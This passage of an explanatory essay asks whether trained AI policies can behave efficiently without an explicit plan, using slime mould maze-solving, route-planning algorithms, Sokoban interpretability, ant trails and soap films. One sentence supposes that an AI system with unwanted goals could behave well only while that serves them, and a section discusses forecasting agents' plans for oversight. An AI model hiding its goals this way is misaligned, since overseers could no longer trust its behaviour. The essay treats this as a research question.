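# Whether learned AI policies can behave efficiently without an explicit plan

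## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A slime mould and a satellite navigation program can both produce the shortest route through a maze. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large, amoeba-like cell made of branching tubes, with no brain or nervous system. *Intelligence* (2000), a short paper in *Nature*, reported that this organism can find the "minimum-length solution" between two points in a labyrinth. Toshiyuki Nakagaki, Hiroyasu Yamada and their colleagues let the cell fill every corridor and then put food at the entrance and the exit. According to *粘菌が迷路を最短ルートで解く能力があることを世界で初めて発見* (2000), the announcement by RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where Nakagaki worked, the cell drew back from the dead ends, and then from every connection except the shortest, until one thick tube remained.

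A navigation program starts from a stored map. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) treats the map as a graph, a set of junctions joined by roads of known length. The standard way to find shortest paths in a graph is Dijkstra's algorithm. The program gives the starting junction a distance of zero and every other junction a distance of infinity. It then repeatedly picks the unprocessed junction with the smallest distance and adds that distance to the length of each road leaving the junction. If the sum is smaller than the distance recorded for the junction at the other end of the road, the program records the sum instead. Because no road has a negative length, a junction's distance is final once the program picks it, so the program can stop when it picks the destination. It has then found a provably shortest route before the car moves.

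Somebody who saw only the two finished routes could not tell which system had made which. The same difficulty arises with trained AI systems. A system that gets through a maze perfectly may have worked out the route beforehand, or training may have made it very good at responding to each junction as it comes. Can training produce efficient behaviour without a route worked out beforehand, and how could anyone tell the two apart?

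Mistakes are as hard to interpret as successes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system may pursue a goal but fail at the task because it lacks the ability. It also notes that a system with unwanted goals could behave well for as long as doing so served those goals.

### The basic terms

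Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as it moved through a square grid with walls towards a goal square. This set-up is simple enough to illustrate most of the definitions.

A *state* is the situation at one moment, which in the grid is the square the agent occupies. An *action* is one of the available moves, here up, down, left or right. A *policy* is the rule that turns what a system observes and remembers into its next action. "Go right if possible, otherwise go up" is a policy, even if it performs poorly. A trained neural network is also a policy, with a rule learned in training. *Reward* is a numerical score for what has just happened, for instance 1 for reaching the goal and minus 0.01 for each step on the way. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect more reward over a whole run. Many such methods also learn a *value function*, which estimates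 the total future reward from a state, so a square two steps from the goal gets a higher value than a square ten steps away.

*Local feedback* is a signal available at one place and one moment. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it was, which reveals that wall but nothing else about the maze. For the slime mould, local feedback is the flow through a single tube. The *global optimum* is the best solution to the whole problem. On an empty seven-by-seven grid, the shortest route between opposite corners takes twelve steps, and many routes have that length.

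The *efficiency ratio* is the system's total for the quantity being minimized, such as steps, divided by the total for the global optimum. A system that takes eighteen steps where twelve would do has a ratio of 1.5, and a perfect system has a ratio of 1. Arghal and colleagues stopped every run at 1.5 times the optimal length to exclude cases in which the agent was moving back and forth. They found the optimal length for each grid separately using A\* search, a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm. A\* adds to each square's distance from the start a lower bound on the distance still to go, so it examines squares in the direction of the goal first.

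A *world model* is internal information that lets a system predict the consequences of its actions. The navigation program's road map is one. *Search* means generating several possible courses of action and comparing their consequences before acting. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has an explicit world model and searches with it to choose its moves.

*Model-free training* is reinforcement learning that gives the system no world model and no search procedure. The term describes only what the designers supply, so a network trained this way might still learn to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines one such network. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid, and in which one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Networks of the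 same design, called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), outperform MuZero at Sokoban and improve when given extra computation before a move. This looks like planning, but it could also come from a large stock of learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues studied the network's internals because behaviour alone was not enough to tell which explanation was right.

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, so looking inside it means looking at unlabelled numbers. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the intermediate results, which change with every input. The Sokoban network has three layers, each with 32 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 2,048 per layer, and it updates them three times before each move.

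Interpretability research tries to establish what such numbers represent and how the network uses them. One tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from the activations, such as the direction in which the network will later push a box off a certain square. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it to make decisions. To test that, researchers use a *causal intervention*, in which they change an activation and observe whether behaviour changes as they predicted.

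### Where the work gets done

Something has to eliminate the bad routes, and that work can happen in the world, in training, or inside the system before it acts.

The slime mould searches for a path in the physical world. All the candidate tubes exist, and the shortest is "selected from the existing possibilities", according to *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001). *Slime mold intelligence*, an essay on what such organisms might teach about human organisations, calls the process "entirely myopic and locally embodied". A person who tries every corridor of a hedge maze also searches in the physical world, but has a better memory than the slime mould and must walk extra steps after each mistake.

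*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes methods that learn to predict the solutions to a family of similar problems. These methods exploit the structure the problems share, and can be many orders of magnitude faster than methods that solve each problem from scratch. The weights store what was learned in training, so solving a new problem from the family takes little further computation.

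Route planning offers an extreme case of stored work, without any learning. Bast and colleagues describe databases, computed in advance, that hold the first road to take from every junction towards every other junction. A program looks up the first road, goes to the next junction, and repeats this until it arrives. The resulting route is as short as one found by Dijkstra's algorithm, yet a car that consulted the table one junction at a time would never contain a representation of the whole route. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of junctions, so ten million junctions would need a hundred trillion entries. Usable versions compress the table by grouping destinations that share a first move. A neural network has to compress far more than that. It relies on regularities that carry over from one case to similar ones, and its responses can go wrong where those regularities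 no longer hold.

A navigation system that runs Dijkstra's algorithm after the driver enters a destination computes before it acts, and so does MuZero when it searches. Each system compares where different courses of action would lead for the problem at hand. This alone is a plan in the ordinary sense. Provisionally, a *plan* is an internal state that represents later steps or outcomes and helps select the present action, though researchers disagree about how much more to require.

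Whether a program is planning depends on when and where the computation happens, and hardly at all on what kind of computation it is. Suppose a map company runs Dijkstra's algorithm overnight and stores the answers. A program that later looks up those answers is not planning, but it would be planning if it ran the same algorithm itself when asked for a route.

Real systems mix the three. Modern route planners, as Bast and colleagues describe them, may spend hours preparing a map so that each driver's search takes milliseconds or less. Planners that use live traffic reports also draw on work done in the world, since those reports exist because other cars have already driven into the jam. The proportions can also shift by degrees. A\* search depends on its estimate of the remaining distance. If that estimate were exact, the search would examine only junctions on shortest routes, so a good enough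 stored estimate leaves almost nothing to search for. A language model that reasons in text before it moves, and then backs out of a dead end it failed to foresee, also mixes them. It is therefore usually more sensible to ask how much of a trained policy's work happens before it acts than to expect all of it or none.

### Why the answer matters

Suppose that a bridge closes. The table of first moves will keep directing cars to the bridge until somebody recomputes it, whereas a program that searches needs only one corrected entry in its map to find a detour. The table still works when the destination changes, because the people who built it covered every destination in advance. Stored responses can handle whatever variation the preparation included, so a trained policy that has met thousands of closed bridges may handle the next one without a plan. Planning has an advantage when a change is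 one that nobody prepared for, but this depends on the world model, because a program whose map still shows the bridge as open will plan a route across it.

The other reason concerns oversight. If a system forms a plan before it acts, someone might read the plan in time to stop it. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested how well an agent's next five actions can be forecast from its internal state, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right. For agents with an explicit planning procedure (MuZero, and a system called Thinker that learns how to plan with its model), access to the plans made the forecasts significantly more accurate. The case was less clear for DRC, the design that Bush and colleagues studied, and for IMPALA, the example of an agent that does not plan. Their activations might contain plans, or might just describe the current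 situation in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw game state, in which case a forecast could succeed without any plan. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence of planning, though it is useful to an overseer either way.

Anyone judging whether a given system uses a plan would do best to start by asking how far local feedback alone could get on the task. They should then check how close the system's results are to the optimum and whether training had already covered similar cases. If good performance is still unexplained, they need to define what would count as a plan, then change the task and observe what the system does. If the activations are accessible, they can finally look for a plan there and alter it to see whether the actions change to match.

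## What local feedback alone can achieve

Researchers know unusually precisely how far local feedback can get in the slime mould. Biologists wrote a rule for how a single tube changes, and mathematicians then proved what final state a whole network of such tubes must reach.

### The maze experiment

Nakagaki's team filled the maze with pieces of slime mould, which merged into a single cell. The maze had a pair of alternative corridors in two places, so there were four routes between the two portions of oatmeal. The cell took a few hours to draw back.

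*Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (*Nature*, 2000) claims that the organism can find the shortest route, but it did not do so in every experiment, contrary to the common summary. Where two corridors differed clearly in length, the organism always kept the shorter. The corridors of the other pair differed by only about 2 per cent, and it kept each of them about equally often. Choosing the longer one there makes almost no difference to efficiency (the efficiency ratio stays below 1.02). Miyaji, Ohnishi and colleagues (2008), in *Failure to the shortest path decision of an adaptive transport network*, also note that the organism sometimes makes a mistake in the laboratory, for example where two tubes join the same pair of junctions.

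### A rule for a single tube

*Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* gave an early explanation based on interacting rhythms within the cell. Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007) offered a simpler one in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*. Fibres in the cell contract about every two minutes and push fluid back and forth through the tubes. Fast flow drags on the wall of a tube, and the hypothesis is that this drag lines up the fibres in the wall, so that the tube widens. A wider tube resists the flow less, carries more of it and widens further, while a tube with little flow wastes away. The evidence for this was only qualitative, so Tero and colleagues had a lot of freedom in choosing the equations.

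Their model treats the maze as a graph. Each tube has a fixed length L and a thickness D that can change. (Strictly, D is the tube's conductivity, which rises with the fourth power of its radius, so a tube with half the D is only about 16 per cent narrower.) Fluid enters at one food source at a constant rate of 1 and leaves at the other. The flow Q along a tube is D times the pressure difference between its ends, divided by L. At every other junction, as much fluid leaves as arrives. These conditions determine all the pressures and flows, and each thickness then changes according to

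dD/dt = |Q| − D

The bars mean that only the amount of flow matters, not its direction. A tube grows if its flow exceeds its thickness and shrinks if its flow is less. A dead end carries no flow because fluid that entered would have no way out, so it shrinks fastest. After five units of time, less than 1 per cent of its thickness remains, and in the simulations the dead ends had disappeared by then.

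An example with two tubes shows how the rule favors the shorter of two routes that both carry flow. The tubes join the same two food sources, have lengths of 1 and 2, and each start with a thickness of 0.5. The pressure difference is the same across both, so the flow divides in proportion to thickness over length, which is 0.5 for the short tube and 0.25 for the long one. The short tube carries 2/3 of the flow and the long tube 1/3. By the growth rule, the short tube thickens at a rate of 0.667 − 0.5 = 0.167, and the long tube thins at the same rate. With a time step of 0.5, the thicknesses become 0.583 and 0.417. The shares of the flow are then 0.737 and 0.263, and after another step the thicknesses are 0.660 and 0.340.

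| Steps taken | Thickness, short tube | Thickness, long tube | Flow, short tube | Flow, long tube | Pressure difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.737 | 0.263 | 1.263 |
| 2 | 0.660 | 0.340 | 0.795 | 0.205 | 1.205 |
| 3 | 0.728 | 0.272 | 0.842 | 0.158 | 1.158 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.168 | 0.908 | 0.092 | 1.092 |
| 10 | 0.956 | 0.044 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 1.022 |
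| 15 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| 20 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.001 |

The short tube wins even if it starts with less of the flow. A tube grows when its flow exceeds its thickness and shrinks when its flow is less. Suppose the long tube starts with a thickness of 0.9 and the short one with 0.1. The long tube then carries a flow of 0.818, more than four times the short tube's 0.182, but it shrinks because 0.818 is less than 0.9, while the short tube grows because 0.182 is more than 0.1. A little algebra shows that a tube grows exactly when the pressure difference across it exceeds its length. With lengths of 1 and 2, the pressure difference always lies between 1 and 2, so the short tube must grow and the long one must shrink, however much thicker the long one was at the start.

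### Why no detour survives

*Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* (Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma, 2012) proves that the rule picks the shortest route in every network, not just in the easy case of two parallel tubes. This is far from obvious, because the flow in a tube can reverse direction over time in a tangled network. The proof assumes that each tube has a positive length and starting thickness, that the total flow stays at 1, and that thickness follows the rule above exactly. All the flow ends up on the shortest route, or somewhere among the shortest routes if several tie.

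The proof tracks one number for the whole network, rather than individual tubes, and this number can only fall. Its main part is the amount of tube material (length times thickness, added up over all tubes) divided by the capacity of the narrowest bottleneck. A bottleneck is any set of tubes whose removal would separate the two food sources, and its capacity is their total thickness. The other part is a correction for how far the total thickness of the tubes leaving the source is from 1, and this fades by itself. In the worked example, the bottleneck capacity is 1 throughout and the correction is zero, so the number equals the amount of material, which starts at 1.5 and falls to 1.417, then 1.340, and so on down to 1.

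The number falls because of Thomson's principle, according to which, of all the ways to send one unit of flow through a network of given tubes, the actual flow loses the least energy to friction. Bonifaci and colleagues use this to show that if each tube's thickness matched the flow it currently carries, the network would need no more material, relative to the bottleneck, than it does now. The growth rule moves every tube's thickness towards its current flow, so the number keeps falling until the two match in every tube.

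Agreement between thickness and flow does not by itself guarantee the shortest route, because a detour that carried the whole flow would satisfy it too. But where thickness and flow agree, the pressure drop along a tube equals its length, so the pressure difference between the food sources must approach the length of some route. If it approached the length of a detour, the pressure across the shortest route would exceed that route's length, and its tubes would on balance keep growing forever, which is impossible because no tube ever carries more than the total flow of 1. The pressure difference must therefore settle at the length of the shortest route, which is 1 in the table. This is less than a detour needs to keep flowing, since its pressure drop would have to equal its own, greater length, so its flow dies out.

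Bonifaci and colleagues say they found the falling number by analysing parallel tubes, running many simulations and guessing. No tube computes this number, and the cell doesn't need it. When a system improves steadily by some global measure, that measure may be a good summary of what happens without being represented anywhere in the system.

### What the guarantee depends on

The assumption about starting thickness looks like a technicality but is in fact a serious limit. In the model, a tube with no thickness carries no flow, and a tube with no flow cannot grow, which is why the cell has to fill the maze first. If a shortcut opened after the pruning, the model would never use it. (The living cell can also send out new branches, which the model leaves out.)

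Local feedback is slow to eliminate the longer of two tubes when their lengths are close. For parallel tubes, a longer tube eventually fades at a rate of one minus the ratio of the short length to the long one. In the worked example this rate is 0.5, so the long tube halves about every 1.4 units of time. If it were only 1 per cent longer than the short tube, halving would take about 70 units. Real tubes meander and their flows fluctuate, so it is not surprising that the living cell does no better than chance at choosing the shorter of two corridors that differ by 2 per cent.

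The result also depends on how strongly thickness responds to flow. Tero and colleagues replaced |Q| in the growth rule with a power of it. With a power of exactly 1, the simulated mould always found the shortest path. With a power below 1, all the alternative routes survived, though the shorter ones were thicker. In the two-tube example, a power of 0.5 leaves the long tube with a fifth of the flow permanently. With a power above 1, thick tubes gain too much of an advantage, and the outcome can depend on the starting thicknesses. At a power of 1.2, a route 4.6 per cent longer than its rival won when the shorter one began at about half the usual thickness. At a power of 2, the choice came faster, but a good outcome required more favourable starting thicknesses. In the two-tube case, the long tube then wins whenever it starts more than four times as thick as the short one.

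*Convergence of the Non-Uniform Physarum Dynamics* (Karrenbauer, Kolev and Mehlhorn, 2020) shows that the slime mould's guarantee of success still holds if its tubes react at different constant speeds. It also holds for a range of curved responses, which may differ from tube to tube, so long as each tube grows when its flow exceeds its thickness and shrinks when its flow is below it. The speed of the response can therefore vary a good deal, provided the balance point stays where flow equals thickness. A power of 1.2 causes trouble because it shifts that point for every tube that carries less than the whole flow.

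Karrenbauer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Nakagaki's group spread a slime mould over a rectangular plate with food at opposite corners and shone a bright light, which the organism avoids, on two thirds of the plate. The slime mould formed a bent tube that was longer than the straight line but had less of its length in the light. Changing one constant in the model is enough to produce this behaviour, although an observer could easily over-interpret it as weighing danger against distance. If tubes in the light decay C times as fast as tubes in the dark, the simulated network converges to the route that is shortest when every stretch in the light counts as C times its real length.

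### From mazes to linear programs

The same feedback can also solve a large class of linear programs, which are problems of minimizing a weighted total subject to linear equations. *Two Results on Slime Mold Computations* (Becker, Bonifaci and colleagues, 2017) extends the proof to these problems. The tubes become variables, and their lengths become the weights. Any set of linear equations that has a solution can replace the requirement that flow balance at each junction. At each moment the "flow" is the solution that uses the least energy given the current thicknesses, and the thicknesses follow the same rule as before. From any positive starting thicknesses, the weighted total converges to the minimum, provided that no weight is negative and the problem does not contain the equivalent of a loop of zero length.

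This covers finding the cheapest way to ship goods from several suppliers to several customers, as well as basis pursuit, a signal-processing problem that seeks the solution to a set of equations with the smallest total magnitude. In a network of pipes, the fluid settles into the least-energy flow on its own. A general linear program has no fluid, so a computer has to solve for the flow at every step using all the equations together. Becker and colleagues also analysed a related procedure meant for computers. Their bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the optimal objective value divided by the gap to the next-best candidate, so it is again large when the two are close.

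### The least-action account

*Cognition as least action* (Solé and Pla-Mauri, 2025) argues that physics can already describe a process that reliably finds an optimum without attributing an aim to it. The principle of least action derives a physical system's behaviour from a single quantity, its action. For the actual behaviour, the action is stationary, meaning that small variations leave it unchanged to first order, often because it is at a minimum. For the slime mould, Solé and Pla-Mauri build the action from the power lost to friction and the condition that fluid is conserved at each junction. Requiring this action to be stationary gives the ordinary flow equations, with the pressures as the multipliers that enforce conservation.

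To account for the thicknesses they add the cost of maintaining the tubes, which rises with length and thickness. For two tubes of lengths 1 and 2, with suitable units, the total of friction and upkeep is

1 / (D₁ + D₂/2) + D₁ + 2D₂

In the worked example, the sum of friction and cost starts at 1.333 + 1.5 = 2.833. It falls to 2.680 after one step and 2.545 after two. Its lowest possible value is 2, when the short tube has thickness 1 and the long tube is gone. The minimum cannot have both tubes open, because the conditions on both thicknesses can hold at once only if the tubes are equally long. The proof by Karrenbauer and colleagues also uses the decrease of this sum, so the same quantity falls in the physical and mathematical accounts.

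The paper's title slightly overstates its result because, as Solé and Pla-Mauri acknowledge, least action in the strict sense applies only to the fast adjustment of the flows. The thicknesses change by gradient descent on the total of friction and upkeep, which is a different kind of process. They also leave out the details of the step that would recover Tero's rule exactly. Still, the paper is helpful on the main point, and its comparisons are perhaps more persuasive than its equations. Water seeping through gravel follows the paths of least resistance, and chemical fronts spread along the shortest routes through mazes, but we don't attribute foresight to either. Accurately describing a system as minimizing something therefore doesn't establish whether the system represents what it minimizes.

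### How local the feedback is

The growth rule uses only a tube's own flow and thickness, and Bonifaci and colleagues call the process "fully distributed". But a tube's flow depends on every other tube in the network. In the earlier example with tubes of length 1 and 2, stretching the first tube to length 4 without altering the second raises the second tube's flow from 1/3 to 2/3, so it begins to grow when it would otherwise have shrunk.

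The simulations show this dependence, because at every time step Tero and colleagues have to solve one system of equations for the pressures at all the junctions before they can update a single tube. In the living cell, the flow of fluid sets these pressures, and the model assumes that this happens instantly compared with the slow growth of the tubes. The tubes also compete, because the total flow is fixed and one tube can gain flow only if another loses it.

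So the physics carries global information to each part, in a form the part can respond to without representing the whole. Researchers who compared slime mould networks with the Tokyo railways wrote that the organism does without "centralized control or explicit global information", as quoted in Scientific American's *Slime mold validates efficiency of Tokyo rail network*. The word "explicit" is essential, because an organism with no global information at all could not tell a detour from a shortcut.

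Other maze-solvers also depend on signals that already contain part of the answer. Scientific American reports on experiments by Luke Tweedy and his colleagues in which the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* follows a chemical attractant and breaks it down along the way, so the concentration is always higher ahead on the right path. The amoeba can climb this gradient without a map because diffusion and its own consumption of the attractant have shaped the gradient to fit the maze.

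The same point applies to trained policies. An agent that always steps to the neighbouring square with the highest value follows a rule as local as the slime mould's. But if its value function is accurate, each value already accounts for every wall between that square and the goal. It is therefore misleading to call such a policy "merely reactive", because although it chooses each step reactively, it relies on information about the route ahead.

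### Growth and local optima

Finding the shortest path is well suited to local feedback because it can be written as a linear program. In any linear program, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, so a process that makes only improving changes can end at a worse solution only if it stops early. Many other problems have *local optima*, which are solutions that no small change improves even though a quite different solution would be much better. Local feedback would probably do badly on these.

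*Global Optimization, Local Adaptation, and the Role of Growth in Distribution Networks* (Ronellenfitsch and Katifori, 2016) studies a problem of this kind. A leaf or a retina has to supply its whole area from a single point, losing as little power as possible for a given amount of vessel material. In efficient networks, many destinations share a few large veins, and there are a great many ways to arrange this. The model's growth rule resembles the slime mould's, with a small constant supply of new material to every vessel, but its response to flow has a power of 4/3. Because this power is above 1, one would expect the outcome to depend on the starting network, and models of this type do typically get trapped in inefficient arrangements.

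When the tissue grows, the flow through every vessel rises over time because a larger leaf needs more flow, while the constant supply of material stays the same. Early on, the constant supply dominates and smooths away the network's initial irregularities. As the flow rises, feedback takes over, starting where the flow is strongest, so the main veins form first, then the side veins, then the smallest ones. If the early smoothing lasts long enough, networks with different random starts all end up the same.

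Ronellenfitsch and Katifori tested a local rule with growth on a network of 435 junctions, trying 2,500 combinations of two parameters, each with 20 random starts. The best network had a power loss of 15.93, about 10 per cent below the worst. They compared this with *simulated annealing*, a standard search method that makes random changes and accepts some harmful ones early on to escape local optima. The best of 1,000 annealing runs reached 15.98. The true optimum for this network is unknown, so the comparison shows that the local rule can match a strong general-purpose search, but not that it finds the global optimum.

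The low losses occur only for some settings, roughly when growth is slow compared with adaptation and the constant supply is strong. Elsewhere the feedback fixes the layout too early, and different starts lead to different networks. One such network had a loss of 17.26, or 1.08 times the best. Ronellenfitsch and Katifori suggest that evolution may have selected for the right kind of growth, since it would have had to tune only two parameters instead of specifying thousands of vessels. If so, evolution did part of the work of finding a good network before any particular leaf began to grow. They also say that no global exchange of information is necessary. As with the slime mould, this is true of the growth rule but not of the flows, which they compute from the whole network.

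### Writing down the local rule first

Before crediting a system with a plan, a judge should write down the simplest local rule that would produce the same behaviour. Solé and Pla-Mauri describe an experiment in which two branches of a slime mould grew out from a central food source, met and fused into a closed loop, after which the entire network retracted. The growth rule explains the retraction, because any tube without flow decays, and a closed loop with no second food source has no flow from one end to another. Without knowing that rule, an observer might think the organism had surveyed the area and decided to leave.

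For the agent in a grid, the exercise might start with the rule "step onto the free neighbouring square closest to the goal". This rule is perfect on an empty grid, so a perfect score there is no evidence of a plan. If a U-shaped wall stands in the way with its open side towards the agent, an agent following the rule walks into the pocket and stays there. An agent that walks round the wall without entering the pocket must be using something more, which could be a plan, a learned habit of avoiding pockets, or a value function that already allows for the wall. The judge should therefore write down the rule and the signals available at each step, and ask what information each signal already carries and what process put it there.

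The local rule also has to explain the system's mistakes. The slime mould model predicts slow or arbitrary choices between routes of nearly equal length, and no response to a corridor that opens after the pruning. A planner with an up-to-date map would have little trouble with either. If a system makes the errors that the local rule predicts, the rule is probably the better explanation. But the rule is no longer the simple explanation if each new observation requires another exception to it, and it is then reasonable to look for a plan.

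## Measuring the distance from the optimum

The efficiency ratio is easy to calculate for a maze, because anyone can measure the corridors and find the shortest route. The best-known evidence that the slime mould is efficient comes from a harder problem, for which nobody has established the optimum.

### The Tokyo railways

Tero, Takagi and colleagues (2010), in *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design*, placed 36 pieces of food in the pattern of the cities around Tokyo and a small slime mould at Tokyo. The organism spread over most of the available area and then thinned out into tubes linking the food. In some runs, the researchers shone bright light on the areas representing high ground, lakes and sea, since these had constrained the railway builders too.

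The slime mould's networks were compared with the real railways on three measures. Total length represents construction cost. Mean distance is the length of the shortest route through the network between two cities, averaged over all pairs. Fault tolerance is the probability that the network stays connected when a single link breaks. Length and distance were both expressed relative to their values for the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest network that connects all the cities using only direct links between them. It is cheap to build, but it can force long detours between neighbouring cities, and any break cuts it in two.

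| Measure | Railways | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length (tree = 1) | 1.8 | 1.75 ± 0.30 over 21 runs |
| Mean distance (tree = 1) | 0.85 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| Single breaks that isolate some part | 4% | 14 ± 4% with the light, 20 ± 13% without |

The slime mould's networks were about as long as the railways and offered equally short routes, but a single break was roughly three to five times as likely to cut off part of the network.

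None of this gives an efficiency ratio, because the railways are not an optimum. Tero and colleagues themselves remark that most transport networks grew up without clear global design principles. The measures also conflict, since extra links improve fault tolerance and add length, so there is no single best network until somebody decides how much each measure counts. The researchers tried one such weighting, fault tolerance divided by total length, and both the railways and the slime mould scored about 0.5. Their own computer model, an extension of the tube model to many food sources, scored 0.7 with almost the same mean distance. Fault tolerance cannot exceed 1, so a score of 0.7 means a total length of at most 1.43, at least a fifth less than the railways. By that standard neither network was the best available. (The extra length might still pay off if several links failed at once, which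 the measure ignores.)

The model's resemblance to the Tokyo railways also depended partly on the chosen settings. One pair produced a network very like the railways, while others came close to the bare spanning tree. The living networks varied from run to run too. The convergence proof for the tube model doesn't apply to these networks, because it covers only one source and one destination. *Physarum-inspired Network Optimization* (Sun, 2017), a review of algorithms based on the organism, still lists as unanswered the question of why the slime mould can solve some network problems. The Tokyo experiment shows that the slime mould does about as well as a railway system that engineers and planners built over many decades, which is impressive but doesn't show how close either network is to the optimum.

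When the optimum is unknown, the ratio can often still be bounded. Suppose an agent takes a 30-metre route between two points 25 metres apart in a straight line. No route can be shorter than 25 metres, so the ratio is at most 1.2 wherever the walls are. If somebody finds a 28-metre route, the ratio is at least 1.07. Knowing only that another agent's route is the same length gives neither bound.

### Ants on a double bridge

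The same feedback can lead an ant colony to choose the shorter of two paths or miss it, depending on when each path opens. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg studied this in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (1989) with a double-bridge experiment, in which the bridge between a nest and a food source split into two branches, one twice as long as the other. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz summarize the results in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (2000). When both branches were open from the start, the colony chose the short one in most of 14 runs. In another 18 runs, the experimenters added the short branch 30 minutes after the long one, and the colony generally kept using the long one.

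Ants lay a chemical called a pheromone as they walk, and they tend to take the branch that has more of it. Suppose two ants set out together, one on each branch, and the crossing takes one minute on the short branch and two on the long one. After two minutes, the ant on the short branch has been to the food and back, marking its branch twice, while the other ant is just reaching the food and has marked the long branch once. Ants at either end now find more pheromone on the short branch, so most of them take it, and their marks increase the difference.

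If only the long branch is open for the first half hour, every ant marks it. When the short branch opens, it has no pheromone, so few ants enter it, and the rest keep renewing the trail on the long branch. This species' pheromone fades too slowly for the colony to switch. The amount of pheromone on a branch depends on how many ants have used it, and the branch's length affects that amount only through the timing of the early trips.

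A colony that stays on the long branch of the bridge has an efficiency ratio of 2, but it would probably have had a ratio close to 1 if both branches had opened together. So the ratio depends on history as well as on the system and the task. Bonabeau and colleagues note that even with both branches open, the ants succeed only statistically, because a colony can get stuck on the long branch if the first ants happen to mark it.

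Programmers had to change this feedback before using it in a method called ant colony optimization. They make the artificial pheromone evaporate much faster than the real one, typically by half in every round, so an unused trail loses 99.9 per cent of its strength in ten rounds. They also changed what the pheromone measures. In the version for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities), each artificial ant completes a whole tour before laying any pheromone, and it lays less on a longer tour. Later ants still respond to what they find at each city, but the pheromone there now reflects the lengths of complete tours. The good results of these algorithms therefore do not show what purely local feedback can do.

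### Soap films and rivers

This kind of lock-in comes from an outdated signal. Local feedback can also get stuck when its signal is perfectly accurate, if the problem has local optima (here, local minima, since the aim is to minimize a total).

Suppose four towns stand at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and somebody wants to connect them with as little road as possible. Roads along three sides have a total length of 3, and two diagonals that cross in the middle have a total length of 2.828. The shortest network has a length of 2.732 (exactly 1 + √3). It has two junctions inside the square, joined by a short road, and three roads meet at each junction at angles of 120 degrees. The ratio to this shortest length is therefore 1.10 for the three sides and 1.04 for the diagonals. A network that may add junctions to save length is called a *Steiner tree*. The three sides form a minimum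 spanning tree, which is the type of network the Tokyo comparison used as its unit, so that unit was not the shortest possible network either.

On the square, small improvements are enough to reach the optimum. If the central junction of the cross splits into two junctions 0.1 apart, the total length falls from 2.828 to 2.791, and it keeps falling as they move apart until it reaches 2.732. Small changes to the network made of three sides lead to the same solution.

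If the square is stretched into a rectangle 1.2 wide and 1 high, the two junctions can lie side by side, for a total length of 2.932, or one above the other, for 3.078. Small changes make either arrangement longer. To get from the longer arrangement to the shorter one, the junctions have to meet and then separate in the other direction, and the total length is at least 3.124 while they are together. A process that accepts only improvements will therefore stay at 3.078 once it gets there, which is 1.05 times the optimum. *Slime mold intelligence* argues that a myopic process cannot accept a sacrifice now for a larger gain later, and predicts that slime moulds will find local optima rather than global ones. This prediction is too pessimistic for shortest paths, as the convergence proof shows, but it fits problems like this one.

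Soap films carry out this kind of process physically. A film between two parallel plates joined by pins contracts until no small movement can shrink it further, and seen from above it forms a tree that connects the pins. In *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films*, Dutta, Khastgir and Roy (2008) placed six pins at the corners of a regular hexagon. With sides of length 1, the shortest tree has a length of 5. With very thin pins, the films settled into this tree or into trees of length 5.196 or 5.292, depending on how the experimenters drew the plates out of the soap solution. Slightly thicker pins made longer trees stable, and the most common of these additional trees had a length of 5.359, or 1.07 times the shortest length.

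Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, tested a claim by two other researchers that soap films quickly find the shortest Steiner tree, an NP-hard problem for which no known method is fast on every large case. Aaronson used glass plates and copper rods to try cases with three to seven pegs. The film usually formed the best tree with three or four pegs, but it did worse with more. Dipping the same pegs again could produce an entirely different tree, and sometimes the film failed to connect all the pegs. The experiment was informal and Aaronson reports no success rates, but the results agree with the more careful measurements on the hexagon.

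Rivers get stuck on a much larger scale. Water loses energy as it flows downhill, and because larger streams have gentler slopes, the loss along a stretch of river grows roughly with the square root of the flow. Over a given distance, two streams that carry one unit of water each lose 2 units of energy in total, while a single stream that carries both units loses 1.41. Merging saves energy, so efficient river networks branch like trees, but a landscape allows a vast number of different trees. *Cellular Models for River Networks* simulates an evolving landscape without assuming that energy loss should be low. The total loss still falls almost steadily and then settles on different plateaus.

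Real rivers resemble these local minima more than they resemble the optimum. *An Analytical and Numerical Study of Optimal Channel Networks* derived the distributions of drainage area and stream length for a river system with the lowest possible energy loss. These distributions do not match measurements of real rivers, but the statistics of local minima do. *Variational Analysis of Landscape Elevation and Drainage Networks* (2019) likewise reports that imperfect networks look more natural than the nearly optimal ones that simulated annealing finds. The likely reason, according to *Local minimal energy landscapes in river networks*, is that only exceptional events can change a river's course radically. This is a useful precedent for judging other systems, because researchers inferred how the rivers had formed from the particular way they fall short of the optimum. A single efficiency score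 would have shown only how far short they fall.

### When each driver takes the fastest road

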